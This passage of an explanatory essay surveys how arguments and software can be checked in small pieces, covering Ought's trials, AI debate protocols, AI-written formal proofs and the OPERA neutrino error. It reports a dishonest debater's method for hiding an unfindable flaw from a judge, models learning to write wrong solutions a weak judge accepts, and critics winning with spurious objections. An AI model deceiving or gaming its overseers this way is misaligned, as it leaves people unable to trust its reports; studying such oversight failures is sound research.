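| The claim with subclaims and quotations (about four steps) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%, so judging the steps separately helped. But Ought chose the passing mark for each row after seeing the judgments, so the figures look better than they would in a fresh test. Two other passing marks gave accuracies of 59% and 55%. Under the last row's passing mark, a single sceptic could come close to vetoing a claim, because almost the lowest estimate anyone gave for a step had to be above 23%. An average argument of this size received about 32 judgments, which helps explain why more than half of the true claims failed.

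Ought then used a more ordinary passing mark and looked at the nine false claims that got through. In eight of them, the judges didn't notice that evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the whole world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasized the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. These seem to support the claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations and no quotation can show that something is absent.

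Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The claim was plausible because the supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", but a sentence elsewhere in the review, which the judge never saw, mentioned that one of them had graduated from college. A valid step in a formal proof stays valid whatever else is true, but here one unseen sentence was enough to reverse a reasonable judgment. Giving every judge the whole review would solve the problem, but then the judges would no longer be working with little context.

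### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Ought paid for a judgment on every step, which becomes too expensive when an argument has thousands of them. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate that avoids this. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a person decides who wins. In the recursive version, one debater splits a claim into subclaims and the other picks the subclaim it thinks is false. They repeat this until the remaining statement is simple enough for a person to judge. The judge sees only one path through the argument, so the method relies on the second debater to find any flaw.

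*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on trials with human debaters and judges, mostly about physics problems. Barnes and Christiano fixed several weaknesses, including words that shift in meaning. Their remedy for shifting words is to save a copy of an AI debater whenever it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack. If the drug company's debater had to state how large a "significant" reduction is, any answer would expose a flaw in either the first step or the second.

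They had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither debater could find, even though both knew the conclusion was false. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick calculation shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that it is prime by splitting the possible factors into a thousand ranges and asserting that each contains none. The honest debater knows at least one assertion is false, but would have to factor the number to find out which.

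Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. Exactly one of these assertions is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. If nobody knows whether A is true, each assertion has a 50% chance of being correct.

The debater then defends each assertion in the same way, using a new statement each time. There are four assertions after the second round and 1,024 after the tenth, and still only one is false, so each one has a 99.9% chance of being true.

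Even a judge with time to read all 1,024 assertions may not be able to tell this argument from an honest one. Suppose the judge always spots a false assertion but also rejects 1% of the true ones by mistake. The judge will reject about 11 assertions in the dishonest argument and about 10 in an honest one of the same size. Chance typically moves these totals by about three, so the judge can't use them to tell which argument is honest. If the judge wrongly rejected only one true assertion in 10,000, an honest argument would still fail about 10% of the time. Looking again at the rejected assertions would correct careless mistakes, but not those caused by vague wording or a lack of expertise.

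The physics debates had this problem with much shorter arguments. Two honest arguments had each reached around 30 statements with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final statement to favour the honest debater, a requirement Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable. The judge couldn't rely on the debaters' objections either, because an honest debater could only say that some unknown step must be wrong, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

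In a Lean project, nobody has to guess where a flaw is, because the kernel checks every step and makes almost no mistakes.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the second debater an easier job. The prover, Alice, defends an answer to a yes-or-no question. The estimator, Bob, only has to estimate probabilities and doesn't have to locate a flaw. Slightly simplified, the debate goes as follows.

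1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is "yes".
2. Alice predicts whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A fixed rule works out what these probabilities imply for the claim that Alice split. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, she gains points on average. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points.
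5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. At the last level, a person judges the remaining statement, and Alice gains or loses points depending on how Bob's probability compares with the verdict.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise each round.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which one. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true but still gives the main claim almost no chance. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is probably off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way at the next level, he will probably be off by about 1 point. Alice has almost nothing to gain from his errors, even though he never had to find the flaw.

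The protocol works only for stable arguments, in which small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. This must hold for every ε, however the subclaims' errors are correlated.

For example, suppose the question is whether most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 of them do. At least 17 of those 66, about a quarter, would have to be wrong to change the answer, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 studies support the drug, a single error changes the answer and ρ is 50.

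The main theorem has two parts. In both, d is the number of levels in the debate.

- If Alice is honest, can answer all her subclaims and has a ρ-stable argument, her expected score is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who keeps her average score to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here c is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is an error that Bob can shrink by computing more.

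With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice scores at least 1/256 on average. If she answers only 60% of the questions correctly, Bob can hold her to 60% of that, plus η. Training her to score well should therefore make her answer correctly. (The first version of the theorem was wrong because of a flaw in the definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error and joined the paper, which appeared in revised form in July 2026.)

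### Why a proof is the hardest case

A proof is as unstable as an argument can be, because every step has to hold. If a conclusion needs all 99 of its subclaims, one false subclaim overturns it, and ρ is 99.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol in which Bob wins at once if Alice's argument is less stable than the rules allow. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the conclusion. If Alice's original answer is wrong, each debate has a probability of at least 1/ρ^d of exposing the error.

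Suppose again that there are three levels and each claim has 99 subclaims. With ρ = 4, the chance of exposing a wrong answer is at least 1 in 64, so 300 debates will expose it about 99% of the time. If every subclaim has to hold, the guaranteed chance falls to 1 in 970,299. The bottom level of the argument has 970,299 statements, so debate then has no advantage over checking all of them.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. Both protocols deal with obfuscated arguments by rejecting every argument that is too sensitive, so an honest debater whose argument is correct but too sensitive will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this rejection reasonable for arguments that depend on imprecise human judgments. They suggest that future debaters could prove mathematical subclaims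 in Lean and use debate for the rest.

The computation Bob may need in the original protocol also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. With ten subclaims this factor is already more than a billion, so the theorem is of no practical use for a single vote among 99 studies. In addition, the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists by constructing him with a procedure that requires the right answers in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could run this procedure, so training would have to find Bob some other way.

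Both protocols also assume that the final human judgments are correct and that everyone agrees on how the subclaims combine. The drug argument violates the second assumption because the logician approved a combination that depended on reading one word in two ways.

### Debate with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to play Alice and Bob in debates over answers to questions about long passages. Training had little effect. With the smallest model, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice's score stayed mostly below zero. In a sample debate with a larger model, Bob's probabilities were all near 50%, although he could see the passage. Alice's subclaims also drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support.

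Guan and Hou don't regard this as a refutation of the theory. They didn't test whether the models could handle obfuscated arguments. The models failed at an earlier step, splitting an English claim into relevant pieces. A much stronger model might be able to do this, but nobody is known to have repeated the experiment with one.

Simpler forms of debate have worked better. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems and to criticize its own solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model gradually learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, but adding one kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when a program checked the answers during training.

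The critic could mislead the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues had to limit criticisms to 150 words. They also describe a similar experiment by another team, in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

It is unclear how much a longer exchange helps. Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round made up for a weaker judge, but *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports no benefit from rebuttals on problems in code, logic and mathematics. The critic in that study was free to agree with the solution, which may have left less to rebut. In both studies the judge read the whole solution, so neither shows whether a judge could work while seeing only a single step.

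### Can models find the first wrong step?

Another approach is to give a model a complete informal proof and ask it to find the first error. *FaithSieve* (2026) distinguishes two ways of scoring the answer. Binary accuracy counts how often the model correctly accepts or rejects a proof. Exact accuracy also requires the model to identify the first wrong step when the proof is flawed. A model that rejects a flawed proof because of a harmless step gets credit for binary accuracy but not for exact accuracy.

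*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) tested several models on two collections of flawed solutions. The table shows how often the models identified the first wrong step.

| Method | VtG | PRM800K |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a step at random | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 39% |
| GPT-4o with a correct solution to compare | 64% | 44% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 55% | 43% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro with a correct solution to compare | 64% | 50% |

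These models are several generations old, and current ones are far better at mathematics, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the best models can do in late 2026. The small benefit from seeing a correct solution is more informative, because it suggests that knowing the right answer is not enough to find where someone else's reasoning went wrong.

Models still often had trouble locating errors in 2026. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) used proofs in which each step rewrites an expression by a named rule. For one class of mistakes, the most common failure for most models was naming the wrong step as the first error. Models also found some errors harder to diagnose than others. If a step turns 3(x + 2) into 3x + 6 but cites the rule that a + b = b + a, a reader can see that the rule doesn't fit. But when a step cites the correct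 rule and gets 3x + 2, the reader has to apply the rule, get 3x + 6, and compare.

Researchers already use models to judge arguments step by step. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 find the earliest wrong step in solutions to mathematics problems. Its instructions included the basic rule of local checking, that a valid step from an earlier wrong result is not an error. But the model also received the whole solution, as well as a reference solution and the correct answer, neither of which would be available to a judge of a new argument.

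Research mathematics is a harder test, and there is less data. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) presents a method that checks an informal proof block by block, and a benchmark of 16 AI-written proofs that mathematicians had refereed. The referees found 24 errors in 13 of the 16 proofs. A checker that rejected every proof would be correct on 81% of them, so it matters whether a checker finds the actual errors. The method also separately checks that the proof addresses the assigned problem.

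### What better rules could repair

An argument in ordinary language can meet some of the five conditions for local checking. Ought's arguments had agreed starting points because every quotation came from one review. Writers can also make a statement more exact by replacing a word such as "significantly" with a number, though they can't do this for every word.

In ordinary language, it is harder to write a step that can be judged without the rest of the argument. The judges of the claim about high-school activists needed a fact from elsewhere in the review, and nobody could have listed in advance everything that might change their minds. Combining steps also reduces certainty, because even a good inference from a few quotations leaves some doubt, and the doubts accumulate.

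An AI judge should give the same verdict on an argument whoever submits it, provided its developers freeze the model and its instructions and remove the randomness from its answers. This may look like mechanical acceptance, but the judge can still make the same mistakes every time, and Kenton and colleagues' models learned to exploit such a judge.

Strangers can still help by pointing out specific faults, as they can with the statements in a Lean project. Someone who spots the problem in the drug argument can make it visible to anyone by putting the first two steps side by side and asking how large a "significant" reduction is.

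## Software assembled from separately verified parts

Programmers divide their work into parts that others can use without reading the code. In Ought's relay programming trials, one volunteer could write a function that tested for primes and later volunteers could call it, but the notes explaining it were in English. If a programmer instead describes a part in a formal language, a computer can check the code against the description. This is called formal verification, and it can divide the checking of a program much as lemmas divide the checking of a proof.

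### Contracts between functions

A function's contract has a precondition, which states what must be true of its inputs, and a postcondition, which states what will then be true of its result. The example below is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

```
method DigitSum(n: int) returns (sum: int)
  requires 0 <= n <= 999
  ensures 0 <= sum <= 27
{
  sum := n / 100 + (n / 10) % 10 + n % 10;
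}

method Record(n: int, counts: array<int>)
  requires 0 <= n <= 999
  requires counts.Length == 28
  modifies counts
{
  var s := DigitSum(n);
  counts[s] := counts[s] + 1;
}
```

`DigitSum` adds up the digits of a number from 0 to 999. `Record` counts how often each digit sum occurs, using a table with 28 entries numbered 0 to 27. The `requires` lines are preconditions and the `ensures` line is a postcondition. In some languages, writing to entry 28 of such a table could overwrite something else in memory.

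The verifier checks the two functions separately. For `DigitSum`, it assumes that n is between 0 and 999. Each of the three digits is then at most 9, so the sum is between 0 and 27. For `Record`, the verifier uses only the contract of `DigitSum`, not its code. It checks that n meets the precondition, assumes the postcondition, and concludes that s is a valid entry in the table.

A programmer can therefore replace the code inside `DigitSum` with a faster version without affecting the proof of `Record`. But if someone changes `Record` to accept numbers up to 9,999, the verifier reports an error where `Record` calls `DigitSum`, because n may now be too large. The digits of 9,999 add up to 36, which is outside the table.

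Contracts do the job of lemma statements, with one difference. Two functions can depend on each other in a circle:

- IsEven(0) is true. For larger n, IsEven(n) returns IsOdd(n − 1).
- IsOdd(0) is false. For larger n, IsOdd(n) returns IsEven(n − 1).

The contracts of IsEven and IsOdd require the right answer for every n from 0 up, and each function is correct if the other meets its contract. The same kind of circular reasoning allowed two contributors to "prove" that 7 is even and 8 is odd. It does no harm here, because each call is about a smaller number and the calls stop at 0. But suppose IsEven(n) returned the opposite of IsOdd(n), and vice versa. Each would still be correct given the other's contract, but neither would ever return an answer. Dafny rules this out by requiring some quantity that shrinks with every call.

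### Programs that run together and share memory

Programs that run at the same time can affect each other at any moment. Assume–guarantee reasoning extends contracts to this case by stating what each program does as long as the others meet certain assumptions. Suppose two machines pass a number back and forth, and each adds 2 before returning it. Each machine guarantees that it sends only even numbers as long as it has received only even numbers. If the first number is even, they all are, because the first machine to send an odd number would have received only even ones and so would have broken its guarantee. Each guarantee relies only on earlier messages, just as each lemma in a proof relies only on earlier lemmas.

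Someone still has to find guarantees that fit together. Cache coherence protocols, which stop a computer's processor cores from using outdated copies of the same data, are a well-known hard case. Proofs about them usually need one large statement that is true of the whole system at every step, and such statements are hard to find. *Towards composable proofs of cache coherence protocols* (2026) avoids needing one for a standard protocol called MSI by verifying two simpler protocols independently and proving that MSI behaves like the two combined.

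Shared memory causes a different problem. Suppose x and y are names for memory cells, y holds 5, and a function writes 4 into x. Afterwards, y still holds 5 only if x and y refer to different cells. A contract can't list every cell that a function doesn't change, because a program may have billions of them.

Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, solves this with a special kind of "and". The statement P ∗ R means that memory divides into two parts that don't overlap, with P true of one and R true of the other. Write {P} C {Q} if running the code C when P is true causes no memory errors and leaves Q true when C finishes. The frame rule is then:

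If {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}.

The frame rule requires that C not assign to any variable that R mentions. In the example, P could be "x holds 3", Q "x holds 4" and R "y holds 5". The proof about C mentions only x, and the frame rule adds the fact about y. It could add any other fact about the rest of memory in the same way.

Research notes from zkSecurity, a security company, apply this idea to machine code that AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. The specification for adding two 256-bit numbers joins separate claims about individual registers and words of memory. One claim is that the sum a + b has replaced b. The proof that follows is about 20 lines long, and nobody needs to read it.

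### Code that arrives with its own proof

In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code, a way for a computer to run a stranger's program safely.

1. The host, meaning the computer that will run the program, publishes a safety policy, such as a list of the memory that a program may read and write.
2. The author sends the program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The host works out from the program exactly what needs proving, and checks the enclosed proof against that.
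4. If the proof passes, the host runs the program at full speed with no further checks.

The host doesn't need to know who wrote the program. If someone tampers with the code in transit, either the proof no longer matches the program or the altered program is still safe. Much as in a Lean project, the host supplies the statement, an untrusted contributor supplies the proof, and a small program accepts or rejects it.

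Necula and Lee tested the idea on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic. The filters run inside the operating system, where writing to the wrong address can crash the machine. Each proof had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran faster than ones made safe by the usual methods, such as interpreting each instruction or adding checks that run every time.

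But hardly anyone distributes software this way. Necula and Lee had themselves identified the main obstacle, the difficulty of producing the proofs. A compiler can generate a proof of memory safety for some languages, but a proof that a program does what its users want took an expert months or years. Alternatives that required less work also worked well enough. Browsers run code from web pages in a sandbox, and the Linux kernel analyses small programs before loading them, without requiring a proof from the author.

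Open-source projects mostly rely on review, tests and the contributor's reputation. In 2024, the engineer Andres Freund found a backdoor in xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include, after noticing that remote logins took half a second too long. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had planted it after about two years of useful work, which had earned them a role as a maintainer.

A proof can replace reliance on the author's reputation only for the properties that the policy covers. For example, a program can follow every rule about memory and still send its user's passwords to a stranger.

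### What an interface can leave out

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch on 4 June 1996. Its navigation software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. One instruction converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format with a maximum of 32,767. The engineers had left this conversion unprotected because the number would never get that large on an Ariane 4 flight. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, so the conversion failed, and the main navigation unit and its identical backup both shut down.

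The software depended on a limit that its interface didn't state. Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer argued in 1997 that a precondition on the conversion would have exposed the problem. But someone would still have had to check that precondition against the new rocket's trajectory, which wasn't in the navigation unit's requirements.

Secrecy can fail even if every part meets its contract and nobody has forgotten an assumption. Suppose one program reports that a company's ten employees earn $700,000 in total, and another reports that the nine employees other than the director earn $560,000. Neither total alone reveals anyone's salary, but together they show that the director earns $140,000. Secrecy depends on everything an observer sees, so proving it for each program separately isn't enough.

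Some definitions of secrecy do hold when programs are combined. A program is differentially private if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, for some small number ε. If two programs each meet this limit and use independent randomness, the pair meets it with 2ε. For ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11 for one program, 1.22 for two and 148 for fifty, so the guarantee weakens with each added program and eventually becomes worthless.

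Contracts about results also don't cover timing. If two tasks each take 6 milliseconds and must finish within 10, both can meet their deadlines on separate processors but not on a shared one.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on verified software, reports five cases in which an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specification. The agents weren't cheating, because the specification didn't require the program to be fast.

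### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that must cooperate, for example to keep copies of the same data consistent. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs, found in more than eight months of searching, in three such systems that had machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar.

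| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't guarantee that a server would carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | An incompatible library could make IronFleet's tool accept an incorrect program |
| Shim layer, the unverified code between the verified part and the network or disk | 11 | Verdi's server crashed if a client's request arrived in pieces |
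| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The shim layer connects verified code to the real machine, where the proof's assumptions may not hold. For example, Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or repeat messages. A repeated message could restore an old value, so a client might see the reply to a request but not the request itself. Three of the shim bugs involved resource limits and could crash a Verdi server when another server had fallen behind.

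The zero in the last row is good evidence for verification, because the team had searched specifically for protocol bugs and had found plenty in mature systems without proofs. The sample is small, though, and all three systems were research prototypes. The 16 bugs the team did find were concentrated in a few hundred lines of code, a tiny part of what was trusted without proof. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to test those lines, and it detects 13 of the bugs.

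### Can AI models write the contracts?

People chose the contracts in the examples so far. In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could choose them, using a test called DafnyCOMP. They joined two to five functions at a time from a collection of programming exercises, so that each function's result became the next one's input. They translated these programs into Dafny, with contracts that the verifier accepted, and then deleted the contracts. The models had to write new ones that would make the whole program pass.

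A contract can be correct and still be too weak. In one example, a model left `sum >= 0` out of the postcondition of a digit-sum function. The function's code was fine, but the next function required a non-negative input, so the program failed. Problems of this kind accounted for 39% of the 900 failures analysed.

In the first version of the study, the best of 13 models succeeded on 7% of the 300 programs, given eight attempts at each. The revised version, *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), has 400 programs, 100 of which have more complicated connections than a chain. The best model succeeded on 2% of the chains, and most succeeded on less than 1%. On earlier tests with single functions, the models had passed more than 58% of the time.

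If a model handled each function correctly 58% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete about 17% of programs averaging 3.2 functions. The actual result was much worse, which suggests that making the contracts fit together is hard in itself. But the tests aren't directly comparable. DafnyBench, one of the single-function tests, deletes annotations from inside a function and leaves its contract in place, so the model never has to write one.

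Xu and colleagues blamed the architecture of current language models. Nobody appears to have published newer DafnyCOMP scores, so it is unclear whether later models have the same weakness. Newer models have done much better on two related tests that supply the specifications, and their failures on those tests suggest which part of the work is still difficult.

*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) takes 849 functions and lemmas from human-written, verified Rust systems, including an operating system and a memory allocator. The model had to prove one at a time while the verifier assumed the specifications of all the others, so each proof was checked locally. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 94%. The team then removed the helper lemmas from 460 of the tasks, so that the model had to break up the proof itself, and its success rate on these fell from 92% to 87%. On the hardest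 project, it succeeded on 41% without the lemmas, at an average cost of $96 per task.

Vero tests whether agents can write complete programs and prove that they meet their specifications. Ye and colleagues gave the agents interfaces and specifications for 43 software projects. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but finished only 27 projects within the 90-minute limit. Specifications that mentioned another module were barely harder than the rest. The agents had more trouble with facts about a whole program, which they could prove only by first finding a property that many functions preserve.

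These results fit experience with blueprints, where most of the skill goes into choosing the lemmas. Once the interfaces are fixed, AI models can fill in most of the proofs. They are less reliable at finding the statements that connect the parts of a large program, although none of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026.

Vero also needed safeguards against its contributors. Its grader accepts only approved axioms and copies each agent's work into a fresh version of the project. Of the specifications that the best agent failed to prove, 14% still failed because the grader rejected its work as cheating. But agents could also submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy, and these exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

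### Who writes the specification?

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early attempt, in 2025, to have an AI agent do most of this work. A researcher directed Claude Code to formalize their own 2009 paper on concurrent programs in Lean, starting with the statements and adding proofs later. The agent sometimes got a concept wrong, wrote the error into its comments and then relied on those comments. The researcher thought the work had probably taken longer than it would have by hand. More than 60% of the code was definitions, and Lean can't check whether those are faithful to the paper.

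Proofs became much easier to produce in 2026. In February, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) noted that AI agents had written a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, but that AI couldn't yet prove the compiler correct. By October, Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) gives the proofs' length as 180 million lines. A person reading ten lines a minute, full time, would need about 150 years to read them.

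In November, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's agents had written over three million lines of Lean to verify the main cryptographic protections in the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions.

Someone still has to decide what proofs like these should prove, even though nobody has to read them. It is safest to take the specification from a source the prover doesn't control. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) translated cryptographic code already in use into Lean and took the mathematical targets from existing specification libraries. Two AI systems supplied the proofs. Apart from the translation step, this is almost exactly what Necula and Lee proposed, except that the laborious work of writing proofs is now automated.

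The Lean proof checker con-leche had an independent target too. Claude wrote the checker and proved it consistent, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, an engineer at the organization that develops Lean. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that "consistent" means everything the checker accepts has an interpretation in set theory, following a model of Lean's logic that Mario Carneiro had worked out earlier. Lean's compiler could still introduce a mistake, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. The Lean and Rust compilers are unlikely to share the same mistake.

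At the other extreme, AI can write both the specification and the proof. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) did this for three existing programs, with almost no human work. The agents proved more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. A theorem that the AI both chose and proved may only restate what the code happens to do, so the bugs are the more useful result. A developer can confirm them without trusting the specification that revealed them.

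What a proof guarantees about a program depends on which theorem was chosen. For example, ten AI agents wrote and verified the compression program lean-zip. One of its main theorems is that if you compress any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompress it, you get the original data back. But a program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem.

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip with more than 105 million automatically generated tests. The verified code had no memory errors. The unverified part that reads archive files crashed on a 156-byte file whose header falsely listed the size of its contents as several exabytes. The tests also exposed a memory error in Lean's own runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. Both faults were outside what the proofs covered, as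 were those in the three distributed systems.

### Which properties meet the five conditions

Software comes closest to meeting the five conditions when the property to be verified is that a program returns the right result or that it never misuses memory. Contracts state these properties exactly, and the frame rule allows each part to be verified separately. If every function meets its contract, the whole program does too, however many functions there are. The verifier's result doesn't depend on who wrote the code.

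Time and memory use can also meet the conditions, but only if each contract states how much the part needs and someone adds up the needs of everything that shares the machine. Secrecy must be defined so that guarantees about separate parts combine into a guarantee about the whole, and even then the guarantee may weaken with each new part. A requirement such as "easy to use" fails the first condition because nobody knows how to state it exactly.

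Agreed starting points are the hardest condition to meet when proving any property of a running program. Mathematicians can adopt an axiom by agreement, but a software proof also relies on claims about compilers, networks or rockets, which can be false even if everyone accepts them. Only measurement could establish whether the network Chapar ran on would repeat a message, or how fast the new Ariane rocket would fly.

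## Scientific arguments and the evidence behind them

Scientific arguments, like proofs about running software, depend on facts that somebody has to measure. Like a proof, a scientific paper has steps and conclusions, so different people could in principle check different steps. One obstacle is that an experiment rarely tests a single statement.

### What a failed prediction shows

The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained the problem in 1906. His argument goes as follows.

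1. A hypothesis by itself predicts nothing that anyone can observe. It makes a prediction only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, such as how the instruments work.
2. An experiment shows that the prediction is false.
3. So the hypothesis is false, or at least one of the auxiliary assumptions is.

A failed experiment doesn't show which of the statements behind the prediction are false. With one hypothesis and ten auxiliary assumptions, 2,047 combinations of false statements could explain the failure. The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls this "holist underdetermination" in *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. A Lean project doesn't have this problem, because a disproof refutes one statement and everyone knows which one to correct.

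W. V. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that people can keep any belief, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs. They could blame the instruments, decide that they were hallucinating, or even revise the laws of logic. On this view, evidence tests a person's beliefs only as a whole.

Duhem's argument is hard to dispute because it is a matter of logic. Quine's is less worrying than it looks. As Larry Laudan objected, being able to keep a belief is different from having a good reason to keep it. In practice, scientists often find the false assumption by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately.

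### Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment announced that neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had sent a beam of neutrinos through the Earth's crust to a detector 730 km away at Gran Sasso in Italy. Light would make the trip in about 2.4 milliseconds. The neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, according to the physicist Matt Strassler. The team had recorded more than 15,000 neutrino events, so chance was an unlikely explanation.

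The theory of relativity says that neutrinos can't outrun light. To turn this into a prediction about arrival times, the team also had to assume, among other things, that:

- they knew the distance to within 20 cm, which light covers in less than a nanosecond;
- the clocks at the two sites agreed to within a few nanoseconds;
- the time signal at Gran Sasso took 40,996 nanoseconds to travel through 8.3 km of optical fibre to the underground clock;
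- they had correctly worked out when the neutrinos set off. This was difficult because each burst of protons that produced neutrinos lasted 10,500 nanoseconds, and nobody could tell which proton had produced which neutrino.

The team first tested the assumption about departure times. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* describes how the laboratory sent pulses only three nanoseconds long. The detector recorded about 20 neutrinos from them, and these also seemed to arrive early. This ruled out an error in the assumed departure times as the explanation, but the test used the same underground clock and fibre, so it couldn't expose a fault in either.

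*Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reports that the team measured the delay in the fibre connection again in December and found it 73 nanoseconds longer than before. By mid-February 2012 they had traced the difference to a badly connected cable. Less light was reaching the underground clock, so its electronics responded late and the neutrinos appeared to arrive early. A second fault, an oscillator that ran slightly fast, had partly hidden the first. With both faults corrected, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with statistical and systematic uncertainties of about 7 and 8 nanoseconds, which is consistent with the speed of light.

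Muons produced by cosmic rays showed when the fault had begun. Some of them fly almost horizontally through OPERA and then through LVD, a detector 160 metres away. The difference between the times recorded by the two detectors shifted in about August 2008 and shifted back in December 2011, when the team reconnected the cable, so the fault had affected all the neutrino data. ICARUS, a neighbouring experiment with its own timing system, also measured seven neutrinos and found none faster than light. As Quine would point out, someone could still believe the original result, but they would have to explain away the cable, the muons and ICARUS separately.

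A referee who checked the fibre delay in 2011 might well have approved it, because the team had measured it in 2006 and again in 2007 by two methods that gave the same answer. The figure was correct then, but it was wrong a year later. A proved lemma can't go out of date like this unless someone changes a definition.

### Why evidence doesn't chain

If p implies q and q implies r, then p implies r. Evidence doesn't work this way, even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose someone rolls a fair die, and two reviewers each check one step of an argument:

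1. The roll is 1, so it is certain that the roll is 1, 4 or 5.
2. Learning that the roll is 1, 4 or 5 raises the chance that it is 4, 5 or 6 from 1/2 to 2/3, because two of the three remaining possibilities are 4 and 5.

Both steps are correct, but together they seem to show that a roll of 1 is evidence for "4, 5 or 6", which it rules out. The 2/3 is right only for someone who knows nothing else about the roll. The second reviewer received the first step's conclusion without the fact behind it, and that fact reverses the answer.

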